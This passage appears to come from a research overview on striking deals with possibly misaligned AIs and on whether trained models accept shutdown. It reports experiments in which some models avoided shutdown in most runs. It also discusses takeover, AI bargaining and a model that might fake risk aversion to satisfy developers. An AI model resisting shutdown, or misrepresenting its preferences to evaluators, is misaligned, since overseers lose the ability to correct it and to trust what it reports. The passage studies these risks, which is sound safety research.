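*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives several reasons for an AI to doubt a human promise. Developers can train it on made-up documents or put it in a fake situation, so a real offer may look like a test of its loyalty. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* therefore considers when developers should not lie to AIs. An AI that does AI research may be better able to tell whether an offer is real, since it would know how hard certain kinds of evidence are to fake.

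Even if the offer is real, the people making it may be unable to keep it. A company can't bind future governments, and a government might confiscate the AI's money. The AI can't sue, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Redwood Research hopes that a foundation with carefully chosen trustees could help, since the AI would then have to rely more on the trustees than on the company. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies less on courts accepting new kinds of claims and more on particular people keeping their word.

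A simpler solution is to pay the AI quickly and irreversibly. This suits an AI that wants something now, such as a donation to a cause it cares about, better than one that wants a share of the distant future. The paperclip AI might accept money, but it would have to spend it on paperclips before anyone took it back.

Humans have the same problem with the AI's promises. They can check at once whether an AI has revealed a real security flaw, but not whether it will refrain from a takeover in five years. The taxonomy therefore recommends starting with deals where humans can immediately verify what the AI provides. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because by showing interest, it admits it has something to hide. One suggestion is to tell every AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that developers learn nothing from the conversation unless the AI accepts a deal.

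If an AI's wishes take almost no resources to satisfy, it may also be morally wrong to make the AI earn them. But developers who satisfy them unconditionally have less left to offer in a deal. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about whether such deals are worth considering.

### What training has produced so far

Current models often accept shutdown when told to. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions said to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell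 to 2 per cent when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once they knew exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The same thing happened when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they were mainly trying to survive. But accepting shutdown during a maths test doesn't tell us much about what an AI would do when it has something important to lose.

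Researchers disagree about how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training. They show that the AI will then very probably avoid shutdown in some new situations, because most of the goals it might have learned would be better served by staying on. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned what theft is. This is a good objection to treating all the goals as equally likely, but it doesn't show that models will generalise as well about shutdown, where the results of Thornley's method carried over only partly from one kind of question to another.

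Early results on risk aversion are encouraging. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* describes training models on a written description of the desired character, with no labelled examples of correct choices. The resulting models were at least as risk-averse as those trained with the comparison methods. The training also changed other safety-relevant behaviour, so developers can't assume they are changing only one trait.

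A model that prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100 may still be willing to gamble for control of the world. It might have learned to be careful with small sums without caring any less about vast resources. Or it might value resources linearly and choose the $40 because it recognises what its developers want to see. The developers could test for this by offering real payments, but the model would need a reason to believe that they would pay.
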